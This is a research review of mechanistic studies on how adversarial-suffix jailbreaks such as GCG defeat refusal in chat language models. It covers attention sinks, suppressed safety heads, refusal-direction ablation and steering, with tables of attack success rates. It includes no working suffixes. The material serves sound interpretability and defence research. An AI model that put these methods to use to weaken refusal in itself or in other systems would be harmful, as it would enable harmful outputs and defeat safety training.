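Some tokens attract far more attention from later positions than their meaning seems to justify. These attention sinks typically include the marker at the start of a text, punctuation and chat template tokens. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that suffix tokens are prone to becoming sinks, and that this affects whether the attack works. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut attack success by up to 84%. Both figures are relative changes, so a 276% rise would take a success rate from 10% to 37.6%. The results held across several models and methods of finding suffixes.

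According to the same work, sink tokens shift the model's internal state along the refusal direction, and these shifts add up from layer to layer until little of the refusal signal remains. On this account, displacement and suppression are successive steps of one process, in which the suffix captures attention and this weakens the refusal signal.

How the sinks lower it depends on what they do. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that sinks which look alike can reflect two different mechanisms. In one, a head that has nothing useful to add directs its attention to a null token, so its update is close to zero. In the other, called broadcast, the sink collects information from across the text and distributes it to other positions.

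Suffix tokens could be null tokens, which switch off heads that would otherwise pass on information about the request's harm, or they could broadcast, adding something that works against refusal or in favour of compliance. The available evidence leans towards broadcasting. GCG suffixes have high dominance scores, whereas a null token would have a low one because it contributes little however much attention it attracts. A null token also couldn't shift the state along the refusal direction by itself, although the heads it silences might have done so. Fesser and colleagues studied sinks in general, and nobody seems to have tested whether the sinks in adversarial suffixes are null tokens or broadcast.

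### Suppressing a few early heads

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* examines which heads normally supply the refusal signal and what an attack does to them. The researchers took the refusal direction in a middle layer and worked backwards through the weights of earlier heads to calculate how much each head adds to it. They then compared harmful requests that the model refused with versions of the same requests that it didn't refuse. From about 10,000 attack samples, they got only 378 such pairs for Llama 2 7B Chat and 176 for Llama 3 8B.

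About 20 heads in each model, mostly in the first four layers, were active on plain harmful requests and much less active under attack. To test whether this loss could cause compliance, the team presented plain harmful requests with no jailbreak and pushed these heads' outputs against refusal:

| Heads changed | Attack success, Llama 3 8B | Attack success, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0% | about 0% |
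| 8 suppressed heads | 95.0% | 81.6% |
| All suppressed heads (21 and 20) | 99.5% | 83.7% |
| As many random heads | 4.0% | 10.2% |

The intervention subtracts a refusal signal, so it was bound to weaken refusal to some degree. The useful comparison is with random heads, where the same subtraction did very little. Suppressing a few early heads is therefore enough to make the model comply, without any increase in its tendency to continue text. The paper doesn't claim that real attacks work only this way.

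The team also traced each head's activity back to the tokens it had read, measuring contributions in standard deviations from the head's average on harmless prompts. The request's tokens contributed almost nothing (medians within 0.15 of zero). The text the attack added lowered the activity of the suppressed heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised that of a group of heads in the middle layers by about the same amount.

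The request contributed almost nothing, as expected under displacement. But the suppressed heads fell well below their level for a harmless prompt, and losing the request alone should have left them roughly at that level. The added text apparently acts against refusal as well as crowding out the request, which again suggests broadcast. However, the sample pools GCG with several kinds of readable jailbreak, so the averages may not describe suffixes in particular.

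### Safety heads and continuation heads

These studies looked for parts of the network that an attack weakens. Deng and colleagues also looked for parts that the attack relies on, so theirs is the most direct test of the competing-components reading. Their jailbreak moves a phrase promising a step-by-step guide from inside the user's turn to just after it. The models normally refuse when the phrase is inside the turn.

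To find the heads responsible, the team used path patching, a form of activation patching that follows a change along particular connections, and scored each head by

$$\Delta=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{cl}}\,\|\,P_{*})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{cl}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{pt}})$$

where $P_{\mathrm{cl}}$ is the model's output distribution on the version it refuses, $P_{*}$ its distribution on the jailbreak, and $P_{\mathrm{pt}}$ its distribution after the patch. A high score is supposed to mean that the patch moved the output back towards refusal. That makes sense if the patch puts a head's output from the refused version into the jailbreak run. The paper describes the opposite direction, under which a head with no influence at all would get the highest possible score. This is probably a slip in the description, since the reported scores single out a small number of heads, mainly in layers 15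 to 17 and 25 to 27 of Llama 2.

The later experiments don't depend on that formula. After sorting the ten top-scoring heads by their effect on attack success, Deng and colleagues removed or amplified three safety heads or three continuation heads together. These are the attack success rates on Llama 2 for three sets of harmful requests:

| Change to the heads | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
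|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Three safety heads removed | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Three safety heads amplified fivefold | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Three continuation heads removed | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Three continuation heads amplified fivefold | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Three random heads removed | 15.6% | 25.0% | 58.0% |

The opposition between the two groups holds on all three sets, and removing random heads has almost no effect.

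Amplifying the continuation heads quadrupled attack success on AdvBench, but removing them only reduced it from 16.0% to 11.2%, so most of the jailbreak's success didn't depend on them. Other heads may take over when these three are missing. Or the three may matter little at their natural strength, and amplifying them may create an effect that the jailbreak itself doesn't have. Removing the safety heads more than doubled the success rate on AdvBench.

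The phrase replaces the model's own first words, so the response in this experiment has already begun with an agreement. A GCG suffix comes before the template tokens and has to make the model produce that agreement.

The name "continuation head" also remains in doubt, since a head that helps the model follow instructions could get the same label. The team tested the function of the safety heads separately by asking the models to classify requests as harmful or harmless, without having to answer them. In Llama 2, removing the safety heads cut the share of harmful requests that the model recognised from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5, removing them left the share at 97.1%, so in that model they seem to control refusal rather than recognition. The team ran no equivalent test on the continuation heads, such as whether they help to predict the next word of a news article.

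The closest evidence comes from a defence that the team built from the same heads. At every step, the model calculates its scores for the next token three times, once normally, once with the safety heads amplified and once with the continuation heads amplified. It then combines them:

$$z=z_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}}-z_{\text{cont}})$$

If the continuation heads supported text prediction in general, subtracting their influence should damage many abilities. In Qwen2.5, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 74.1% to 71.8%. On IFEval, which measures instruction following, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 61.6%, though the same procedure with random heads also lowered it, to 65.1%. In Llama 2, the defence changed both scores by less than two points. These results are only weak evidence that the heads have more to do with following instructions than with text prediction,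 because the defence alters both groups of heads at once and neither benchmark measures how well a model continues ordinary text.

Finally, the models wrote only 32 tokens per response. This shows whether a model switches to a refusal early on, but not whether it would have given a complete harmful answer.

### Opposing heads under GCG

He, Xu and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing the competition explanation on suffixes themselves in *JailbreakLens*. They looked for attention heads whose output directly raises the score of a refusal word or an affirmative word. In Llama 2 7B Chat, where the words were "Sorry" and "Sure", one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusing harmful requests, and one in layer 26 contributed most to affirmative responses to harmless ones. They then measured both heads on seven kinds of successful jailbreaks, including GCG.

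The table uses a scale on which 1 is the affirmation head's average on harmless requests and the refusal head's average on harmful requests:

| Model | Affirmation head, harmful request alone | Affirmation head, with GCG | Refusal head, harmless request | Refusal head, with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.02 | 0.98 | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.15 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.34 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
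| Vicuna 7B | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Vicuna 13B | −0.08 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.73 |

With a GCG suffix on Llama 2 7B, the affirmation head becomes as active as on a harmless request, while the refusal head stays at full strength. The competing-components reading predicts this pattern, but the suppression account doesn't. He and colleagues conclude that all jailbreaks strengthen affirmation and suppress refusal, but in this case their figures support only the claim about affirmation. On the other models, the refusal head weakens by varying amounts. On Llama 3 8B, it loses about a third of the difference between its activity on harmful and harmless requests, and on Vicuna 7B it loses almost none.

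For one GCG prompt, the team also converted the internal state at each layer into the words it would predict. "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among the top five, and "Sure" became clearly more likely only in the last few layers, which indicates that the refusal signal had not already vanished.

These results are less decisive than they appear. GCG's usual target starts with "Sure", so a head chosen because it raises the score of "Sure" was likely to become more active under a successful suffix, whatever the mechanism. Chat assistants also often say "Sure", so the head's activity is a poor measure of a model's general tendency to continue any text plausibly.

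The two heads don't determine the outcome by themselves either. PAIR, a method in which one language model writes readable jailbreaks for another, produced almost the same averages on Llama 2 7B (0.98 and 1.00). Yet for some PAIR prompts, the internal states predicted only refusal words, and the model began by refusing. When both signals are active, other parts of the network must determine the response. He and colleagues measured the heads without changing them, so they didn't show that the attack depends on either one.

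Their result is also hard to reconcile with displacement. If hardly anything from the request reached the template tokens, a head that responds to harmful requests should become much less active. The studies used different models, though, and one late head may pick up traces of the request that don't show up in a score for the whole layer. The suffix may also displace the request strongly in Gemma 2 2B but less so in Llama 2.

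### Is displacement a form of competition?

Strict competition raises the base term in the log-odds used earlier and leaves the reward term unchanged. Displacement shrinks the reward term, because there is little to trigger the learned refusal when the template tokens receive little information about the request. In this sense, displacement is an alternative to the explanation that the model puts language modelling first.

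In a looser sense, the two are compatible. Once refusal is disabled, nothing else opposes instruction following and text prediction, so they determine the response. Someone could describe this as the model giving them priority, and Shayegani and colleagues' wording is broad enough to include it. But that description would then apply to any attack that disables refusal, including one in which a researcher deletes the refusal direction by hand, so it would no longer be specific to suffixes.

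Displacement would be a form of strict competition only if the suffix material that replaces the request at the template tokens itself made compliance a more plausible continuation. The dominance score can't show this, because it measures the size of the suffix's contribution, not its effect. Running the same suffix on the base model could help. If the suffix dominated the template tokens there too but left the log-odds of compliance unchanged, displacement would matter only because it keeps refusal from starting.

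### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet run Deng and colleagues' head-competition test on GCG suffixes together with an independent measure of text continuation, although the necessary methods exist. Researchers would start with requests that a model refuses without a suffix but answers with one. They would also include suffixes that fail, to separate the causes of success from the effects of adding any optimised string. They would identify the important heads using one set of suffixes and requests, then test those heads on another.

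Researchers should measure a head's role in continuation on text that involves neither harm nor instructions. They could switch off each candidate head and record how much worse the model predicts the next words of unfinished articles or stories. The same test on harmless instructions would show whether the head mainly supports instruction following, and on questions about details in a passage, whether it mainly carries content. Repeating these tests on the pretrained base model would show whether the head had the same role before safety training.

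The decisive experiment would keep the suffix in the prompt but reset one group of heads at a time to the outputs they have without it. If resetting the continuation heads restored refusal, and the safety heads had stayed active, that would show the suffix works by competition. If resetting the safety heads restored refusal and resetting the continuation heads did nothing, suppression or displacement would be the better explanation. Resetting heads to natural levels avoids the main problem with fivefold amplification. Researchers could also separate displacement from active suppression by restoring the request's original share of attention while keeping what the suffix contributes. Ordinary knockout can't do this.

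The answer may differ between suffixes, so averaging over many of them could hide two mechanisms. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that could check this by finding, for each successful jailbreak, the smallest set of interpretable internal changes that makes the model refuse again. The method examines jailbreaks individually because different ones may strengthen or suppress different concepts, and a strategy that works for requests about violence may not work for requests about cyberattacks. Applying it to GCG suffixes of different strengths could show whether the most universal ones share a single mechanism while weaker ones depend on the particular request.

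## Measurements of the model's refusal signal

A suffix's effect on refusal should show up at the chat template tokens, however the suffix acts through the attention heads. Researchers can measure that effect as the strength of a refusal signal in the model's internal state. The signal falls sharply under some very effective suffixes, but this explains the model's compliance only if the signal represents refusal.

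### Computing a refusal direction

Most later studies use the method of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the instruction. For one layer and one template position, the refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

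$$r=\frac{1}{|D_{+}|}\sum_{x\in D_{+}}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{-}|}\sum_{x\in D_{-}}h(x)$$

Here $D_{+}$ is the set of harmful instructions, $D_{-}$ is the set of harmless ones, and $h(x)$ is the model's state on instruction $x$. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual instructions and leaves the difference between the two groups. The strength of the signal on a new prompt is the dot product of the model's state with $r$, or the cosine of the angle between them.

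Each combination of layer and template position gives a candidate for $r$. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on a separate set of instructions and kept the one that best controlled refusal while least changing the model's other behaviour.

A difference of averages is only a correlation, so they tested it with two interventions. The first removes the direction from the state at every layer and position, and the second adds it at one layer:

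$$h'=h-\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}h)\qquad\text{and}\qquad h'=h+r$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they normally refuse. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous.

Removing the direction hardly affected the models' general abilities. On the largest model from each of five families, scores on three standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The models therefore already had a tendency to answer harmful requests, and removing the direction exposed it without any visible boost to text prediction.

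The "refusal direction" is so named because changing it changes whether the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger, since the instructions they compared differ in harmfulness as well as in whether the model refuses.

### One suffix on one small model

In the same paper, Arditi and colleagues made the first close study of how a suffix affects this signal. They ran 128 harmful instructions through Qwen 1.8B Chat with no suffix, with an adversarial suffix that worked on many requests, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the refusal signal was high with no suffix and with random strings, but with the adversarial suffix it dropped to about the level of harmless instructions. The random strings rule out the possibility that any added gibberish would have the same effect.

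Arditi and colleagues then found the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions. With the suffix in place, these heads contributed far less, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix. So, at least in this experiment, the shift in attention that Ben-Tov and colleagues later measured occurs in the same heads as the loss of the refusal signal. However, Arditi and colleagues only observed the heads and didn't test whether restoring their attention to the request would bring the signal back.

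These results come from a single suffix on a single model of 1.8 billion parameters, a limit the paper states. The suffix was also unusually universal, and weaker suffixes may work differently.

A broader check comes from another part of the paper, which compares removing the refusal direction with other jailbreaks on the HarmBench benchmark. If suffixes worked only by lowering this signal, removing it altogether should work at least as well. These are the attack success rates, with a separate GCG suffix for each request:

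| Model | Direction removed, no system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | GCG, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 74.8% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 84.3% | 83.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.0% | 6.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% | 36.0% |

GCG and removing the refusal direction work about equally well on the Qwen models. Llama 2's default system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, contains explicit safety guidelines. With that prompt, GCG works clearly better than removal on Llama 2, and on the largest model it succeeds eight times as often. The suffixes there probably do something that removing one direction doesn't. Or they might weaken refusal further by pushing the signal past zero, whereas removal only sets it to zero. Either way, the refusal direction doesn't capture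 everything that makes Llama 2 refuse with its system prompt.

### Ten thousand suffixes per model

Ball and colleagues tested the link between suffixes and the refusal signal on a much larger scale. They used GCG to make 10,000 suffixes on each of two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 1B, with 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. For Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B, they used one suffix per request. They then tried the suffixes on other requests and examined what predicts whether a suffix works on them.

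Let $a$ be the model's state at the end of the bare prompt and $a_s$ its state once the suffix is there. Ball and colleagues define three quantities:

$$c=\langle a,r\rangle,\qquad \Delta=\langle a,r\rangle-\langle a_s,r\rangle,\qquad \delta=\bigl\lVert (a_s-a)_{\perp}\bigr\rVert$$

*Refusal connectivity*, $c$, is the strength of the refusal signal before the attack. *Suffix push*, $\Delta$, is how far the suffix lowers that signal. *Orthogonal shift*, $\delta$, is the size of the change at right angles to the refusal direction, $r$. For example, if $r$ is $(1,0)$ and a suffix moves the state from $(5,1)$ to $(1,4)$, the connectivity is 5, the push is 4 and the orthogonal shift is 3.

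They fitted a regression that predicts the log-odds of success from these quantities. Each coefficient below is the change in the log-odds when a quantity rises by one standard deviation. With a coefficient of 1.34, for instance, that rise multiplies the odds of success by about 3.8.

| Predictor | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, by itself | 1.21 | 0.93 | 1.53 | −0.05 |
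| Orthogonal shift, by itself | 0.97 | 0.82 | 2.00 | 0.29 |
| Connectivity, all three together | −1.43 | −0.30 | −0.22 | −1.37 |
| Push, all three together | 2.46 | 0.88 | 1.34 | 1.12 |
| Orthogonal shift, all three together | 0.17 | 0.46 | 1.20 | 0.27 |
| Fit of the joint regression (pseudo-R²) | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

In the joint regression, a larger push is associated with more jailbreak success on every model. Requests with a stronger initial refusal signal are harder to jailbreak, although the estimate for Llama 2 is too uncertain to support this. The signs of these coefficients are what one would expect if success depended on the signal that remains under the suffix, $c-\Delta$. That would also explain why push alone doesn't predict success on Vicuna. A stronger signal can fall further, so a large push can still leave much of it in place.

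Ball and colleagues also compared the three most successful suffixes for a model with the three least successful. The most successful suffixes greatly reduced the refusal signal, while the least successful barely changed it. This extends Arditi and colleagues' finding well beyond a single suffix. By contrast, the similarity in meaning between two requests was a weak predictor of whether a suffix made for one would work on the other.

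The fit is modest, though. On Vicuna the pseudo-R² is 0.07, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. This measure runs low even for useful regressions, but 0.07 still leaves nearly everything unexplained. The regressions for the two small models use 800,000 pairs of requests and suffixes, but the same suffixes recur across many pairs, so the results are less certain than they would be with 800,000 independent pairs.

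These results are also correlations. In one attempt to go beyond correlation, the team reworded requests to change their connectivity and checked whether the success rate changed too. It changed in the expected direction, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Ball and colleagues and *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) both report that optimising a suffix directly against the refusal signal also produces effective suffixes. Lowering the signal is therefore one way to make a suffix work, but ordinary GCG doesn't optimise against the signal, and its suffixes might work in another way.

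### What the orthogonal shift could contain

The orthogonal shift is hard to interpret because its results differ between models. On Qwen, it loses most of its predictive power once the regression includes push, so it mainly reflected strong suffixes causing larger changes overall. On Llama 2, it matters nearly as much as push.

$\delta$ is a length taken over thousands of dimensions, without a direction, so it doesn't show what changed. It would register a greater readiness to say "Sure", a loss of information about the request, general disruption, or the stylistic features that Zhao and colleagues found in some suffixes (*Unleashing the Unseen*). A stronger drive to continue text could also contribute to it.

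Some of the orthogonal shift may even be a change in refusal that $r$ doesn't capture. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate refusal directions from 11 sets of prompts. Some sets held harmful requests, and others held questions with missing information or tasks that a language model can't do. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. If a suffix moved the state one unit against a second refusal direction whose cosine with $r$ is 0.5, Ball and colleagues' measures would record a push of 0.5 and an orthogonal shift of $\sqrt{1-0.5^2}\approx 0.87$, so most of the loss of refusal would look unrelated to refusal.

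A single direction may be a fair summary of safety refusals, though it is a poor summary of refusals in general. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction computed from safety prompts, refusals fell sharply on most of the safety sets, but the models still refused 30% to 50% of the time on prompts that were unanswerable for other reasons.

The same study gives a reason to be careful with steering, which means adding a direction to a model's state to change what it does. Steering along any of the 11 directions made models refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in nearly the same proportions. The directions differed mainly in how the model worded its refusals. Overlap explains part of this similarity, since adding a direction that has a cosine of 0.5 with $r$ also adds half as much along $r$. But if many directions can cause refusal, showing that one of them does isn't enough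 to establish what it represents.

### Whether the model still recognises harm

A model's recognition of harm could also change without affecting measurements along the refusal direction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) argues that models represent harmfulness and refusal at different token positions. It examines the last token of the user's instruction and the last template token, using plain instructions with no jailbreaks, including harmful ones that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

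At the end of the instruction, the model's states grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, so harmful instructions that it answered lay close to harmful ones that it refused. At the last template token, the states grouped by whether the model refused, and the harmful instructions that it answered lay close to harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues point out that the states at the last template token might still reflect harm, and that the model might have misjudged the harmfulness of the instructions it got wrong.

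They therefore ran a causal test, computing a harm direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two is only about 0.1, so a change in the harm signal would be almost entirely orthogonal shift in Ball and colleagues' terms. Adding either direction made the model refuse harmless requests. They then followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for harmless instructions. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

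The result for the harm direction is convincing, because a direction that merely triggers refusals would be very unlikely to produce "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence, because "No" is a natural way to refuse. That direction may have kept the answer at "No" by promoting the word, regardless of any effect on the model's judgement of harm.

Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was low overall for jailbreaks, but the harm signal stayed high for some of them. They conclude that some jailbreaks suppress refusal without changing the model's judgement. They tested suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates, and their conclusion isn't specific to suffixes.

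A suffix can't change the harm signal at the request's tokens, so the model still represents the harm there. It can change the signal at the end of the user's message, which is now the last token of the suffix. It is unclear whether the signal is still present where the response begins.

To find where refusal comes from, Hu and colleagues took pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a question about making a bomb and the same question about a cake. They copied internal states from the harmful prompt into the harmless one and checked whether the model refused. On Qwen2.5-3B, over 40 pairs, copying had the strongest effect at the tokens just after the harmful word, in the middle layers. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one, a pattern they call a refusal trajectory. It means that the model has already computed much of what it needs for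 a refusal before the suffix starts, and that measurements at the last token miss the effect where it is strongest.

None of the prompts in that tracing experiment contained an attack. The evidence about GCG comes from a detector that the team trained on ordinary prompts, with jailbreaks filtered out. The detector checks the states of a whole prompt for the trajectory. The team set its threshold so that 10% of a set of harmless but deceptively worded prompts raised a false alarm.

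The high detection rates on GCG prompts include many failed attacks, and a model that refuses should show signs of refusal. The last column below gives the smallest share of *successful* attacks that the detector can have caught, assuming that the detection rate and the attack success rate cover the same prompts and that as many of the missed prompts as possible were successful attacks.

| Model | GCG attacks that succeeded | GCG prompts detected | Successful attacks detected |
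|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 55.4% | 96.5% | at least 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 88.3% | at least 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 85.4% | at least 0% |

On Mistral, the detector must have caught nearly all the successful attacks. On Llama, it could have missed all of them, although that is unlikely. The detector might also react to the gibberish in the suffixes, since its threshold was set using readable harmless prompts. The right control for this would be harmless requests with suffixes attached. With those reservations, the results support what the one-way flow of information already implies, that a suffix weakens the refusal signal at the end of the prompt but leaves earlier traces of it in place.

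### Results from other jailbreaks

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason not to fill gaps in the suffix evidence with results from readable jailbreaks, which are more plentiful. The paper measures harm and refusal signals separately for three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and deliberately leaves out GCG. Each attack produced a different pattern at the end of the prompt. DAN, which assigns the model a lawless persona, suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact. CodeAttack, which hides the request in program code, suppressed both. PAIR, which rewrites the request, suppressed the harm signal while the refusal signal stayed active.

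The successful PAIR attacks are an exception, because the model complied while its refusal signal was on. He et al. saw something similar in Llama 2, where an attention head that promotes refusal stayed at full strength under PAIR. A jailbreak therefore doesn't always require a low refusal signal.

Chua and colleagues also measured the signals during the response. With DAN and PAIR, the harm and refusal signals both became strongly active while the model was writing its harmful answer, but it kept writing. This is close to Wei and colleagues' argument that text prediction favours finishing what a response has begun. The measurement somewhat exaggerates the signals' recovery, because the team measured each attack at the response position where its signals peaked. The experiment does not show whether the refusal signal also returns during answers to GCG prompts.

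Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and built a dataset of 10,800 attempts. They then trained probes on each model's state at the last prompt token to predict whether an attempt would succeed. On methods that the probes had seen in training, accuracy was above 80% for three of five models and at least 70% for the other two. On methods held out of training, it was often no better than guessing. Linear probes averaged 47% on Gemma 7B and 62% on Llama 3.1 8B, where chance is 50%. The probes transferred fairly well to new methods only on Ministral 8B, which had little safety training.

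Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features. They may be right, but there is another possible explanation. The 35 methods had very different success rates, with a median of 2% to 26% depending on the model and a maximum above 90% on one model. A probe could therefore do well by identifying which method a prompt used and predicting the outcome from how often that method works. It would then fail on a new method even if all the methods shared one mechanism.

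The probes detected something that affects whether the models comply. When Kirch and colleagues used a non-linear probe to adjust the models' internal states, average compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 21% to 41%. Adjusting the states in the opposite direction lowered it to 5%. Adjustments based on a linear probe raised it only to 28%. A single direction like $r$ may therefore be too simple to capture what determines whether an attack succeeds. The team adds that a universal feature could still exist but be too complicated for their probes to find.

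### Refusal in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so the last template token of the prompt no longer comes just before the reply. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested how much this matters in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They steered the model away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses, and varied what happened to its reasoning:

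| Steering away from refusal | Reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written afresh under steering | 94% |
| No | Copied from the steered run | 48% |

Steering worked much less well when the model's original reasoning stayed in place than when there was no reasoning. The reasoning evidently restores some of the refusal that steering removes. Reasoning written under steering can also weaken refusal after the steering has stopped. With that reasoning in place, the model answered nearly half of the requests.

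This complicates the idea that text prediction works against safety. The original reasoning ended in a refusal, so a model that continues plausibly from it will also refuse. Qi and colleagues showed the same effect on a smaller scale with base models, where starting the response with a few words of refusal was enough to make a model without safety training decline.

Yang and colleagues studied one model and used steering, not suffixes. If the result carries over, a suffix that lowers the refusal signal only at the end of the prompt would often fail on a reasoning model, because the reasoning could restore the signal. A successful suffix would also have to change what the model writes while it reasons.

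### One measurement, two explanations

In each of the suffix studies, strong suffixes lower the refusal signal at the end of the prompt. This drop could mean that suffixes suppress refusal and leave the tendency to comply unchanged, but it could also occur under the competing-objectives hypothesis because of how researchers compute the refusal direction.

Suppose that a model's state has two independent parts, one that promotes refusing, with strength $R$, and one that promotes complying, with strength $C$. On an average harmful request, $R=1$ and $C=0$. On an average harmless request, $R=0$ and $C=1$. The difference of averages is then $r=(1,-1)$, and the "refusal signal" of any state is

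$$\langle (R,C),\,(1,-1)\rangle=R-C$$

So the signal measures the balance between the two tendencies. Consider two imaginary suffixes on a harmful request:

| Input | $R$ | $C$ | Refusal signal | Push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | | |
| With a suffix that removes refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| With a suffix that strengthens compliance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |

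The first suffix works only by suppression and the second only by competition, yet both have the same push and the same orthogonal shift. The orthogonal shifts match because the components of the two changes at right angles to $r$ differ only in direction, and the measure keeps only their length. Neither Ball and colleagues' statistics nor the cosine that Arditi and colleagues used could distinguish these suffixes.

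Removing the direction doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. In this example, removal turns $(1,0)$ into $(0.5,0.5)$, which weakens refusal and strengthens compliance at once. The stable test scores after removal suggest that general text prediction changed little. A constant readiness to comply is therefore a good explanation of what happens when researchers delete the direction, but a suffix may produce the same result in a different way.

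Measuring $R$ and $C$ separately would help, but attempts so far have produced conflicting results. He and colleagues found a refusal head that stayed intact under GCG in Llama 2 7B, which resembles the case of the second suffix. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* reports suppressed early heads, which resembles the case of the first, though not all of the attacks it studied used suffixes.

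Even a full record of the state at the last token might not show whether the suffix suppressed the refusal signal directly. By the later layers, that state partly reflects an outcome already settled in earlier layers. If a stronger tendency to comply outweighed the tendency to refuse in the middle layers, the refusal signal could fall in the later layers as a result, and a measurement taken there would look like direct suppression.

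Zhao and colleagues sorted instructions by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. This separates harm from refusal, but not refusal from compliance, because nearly every response to an instruction is one or the other. The unfinished articles suggested earlier for testing continuation heads would help here too. Researchers could compute a continuation direction from such text and track it layer by layer under GCG suffixes, to see whether the continuation signal rises before the refusal signal falls.
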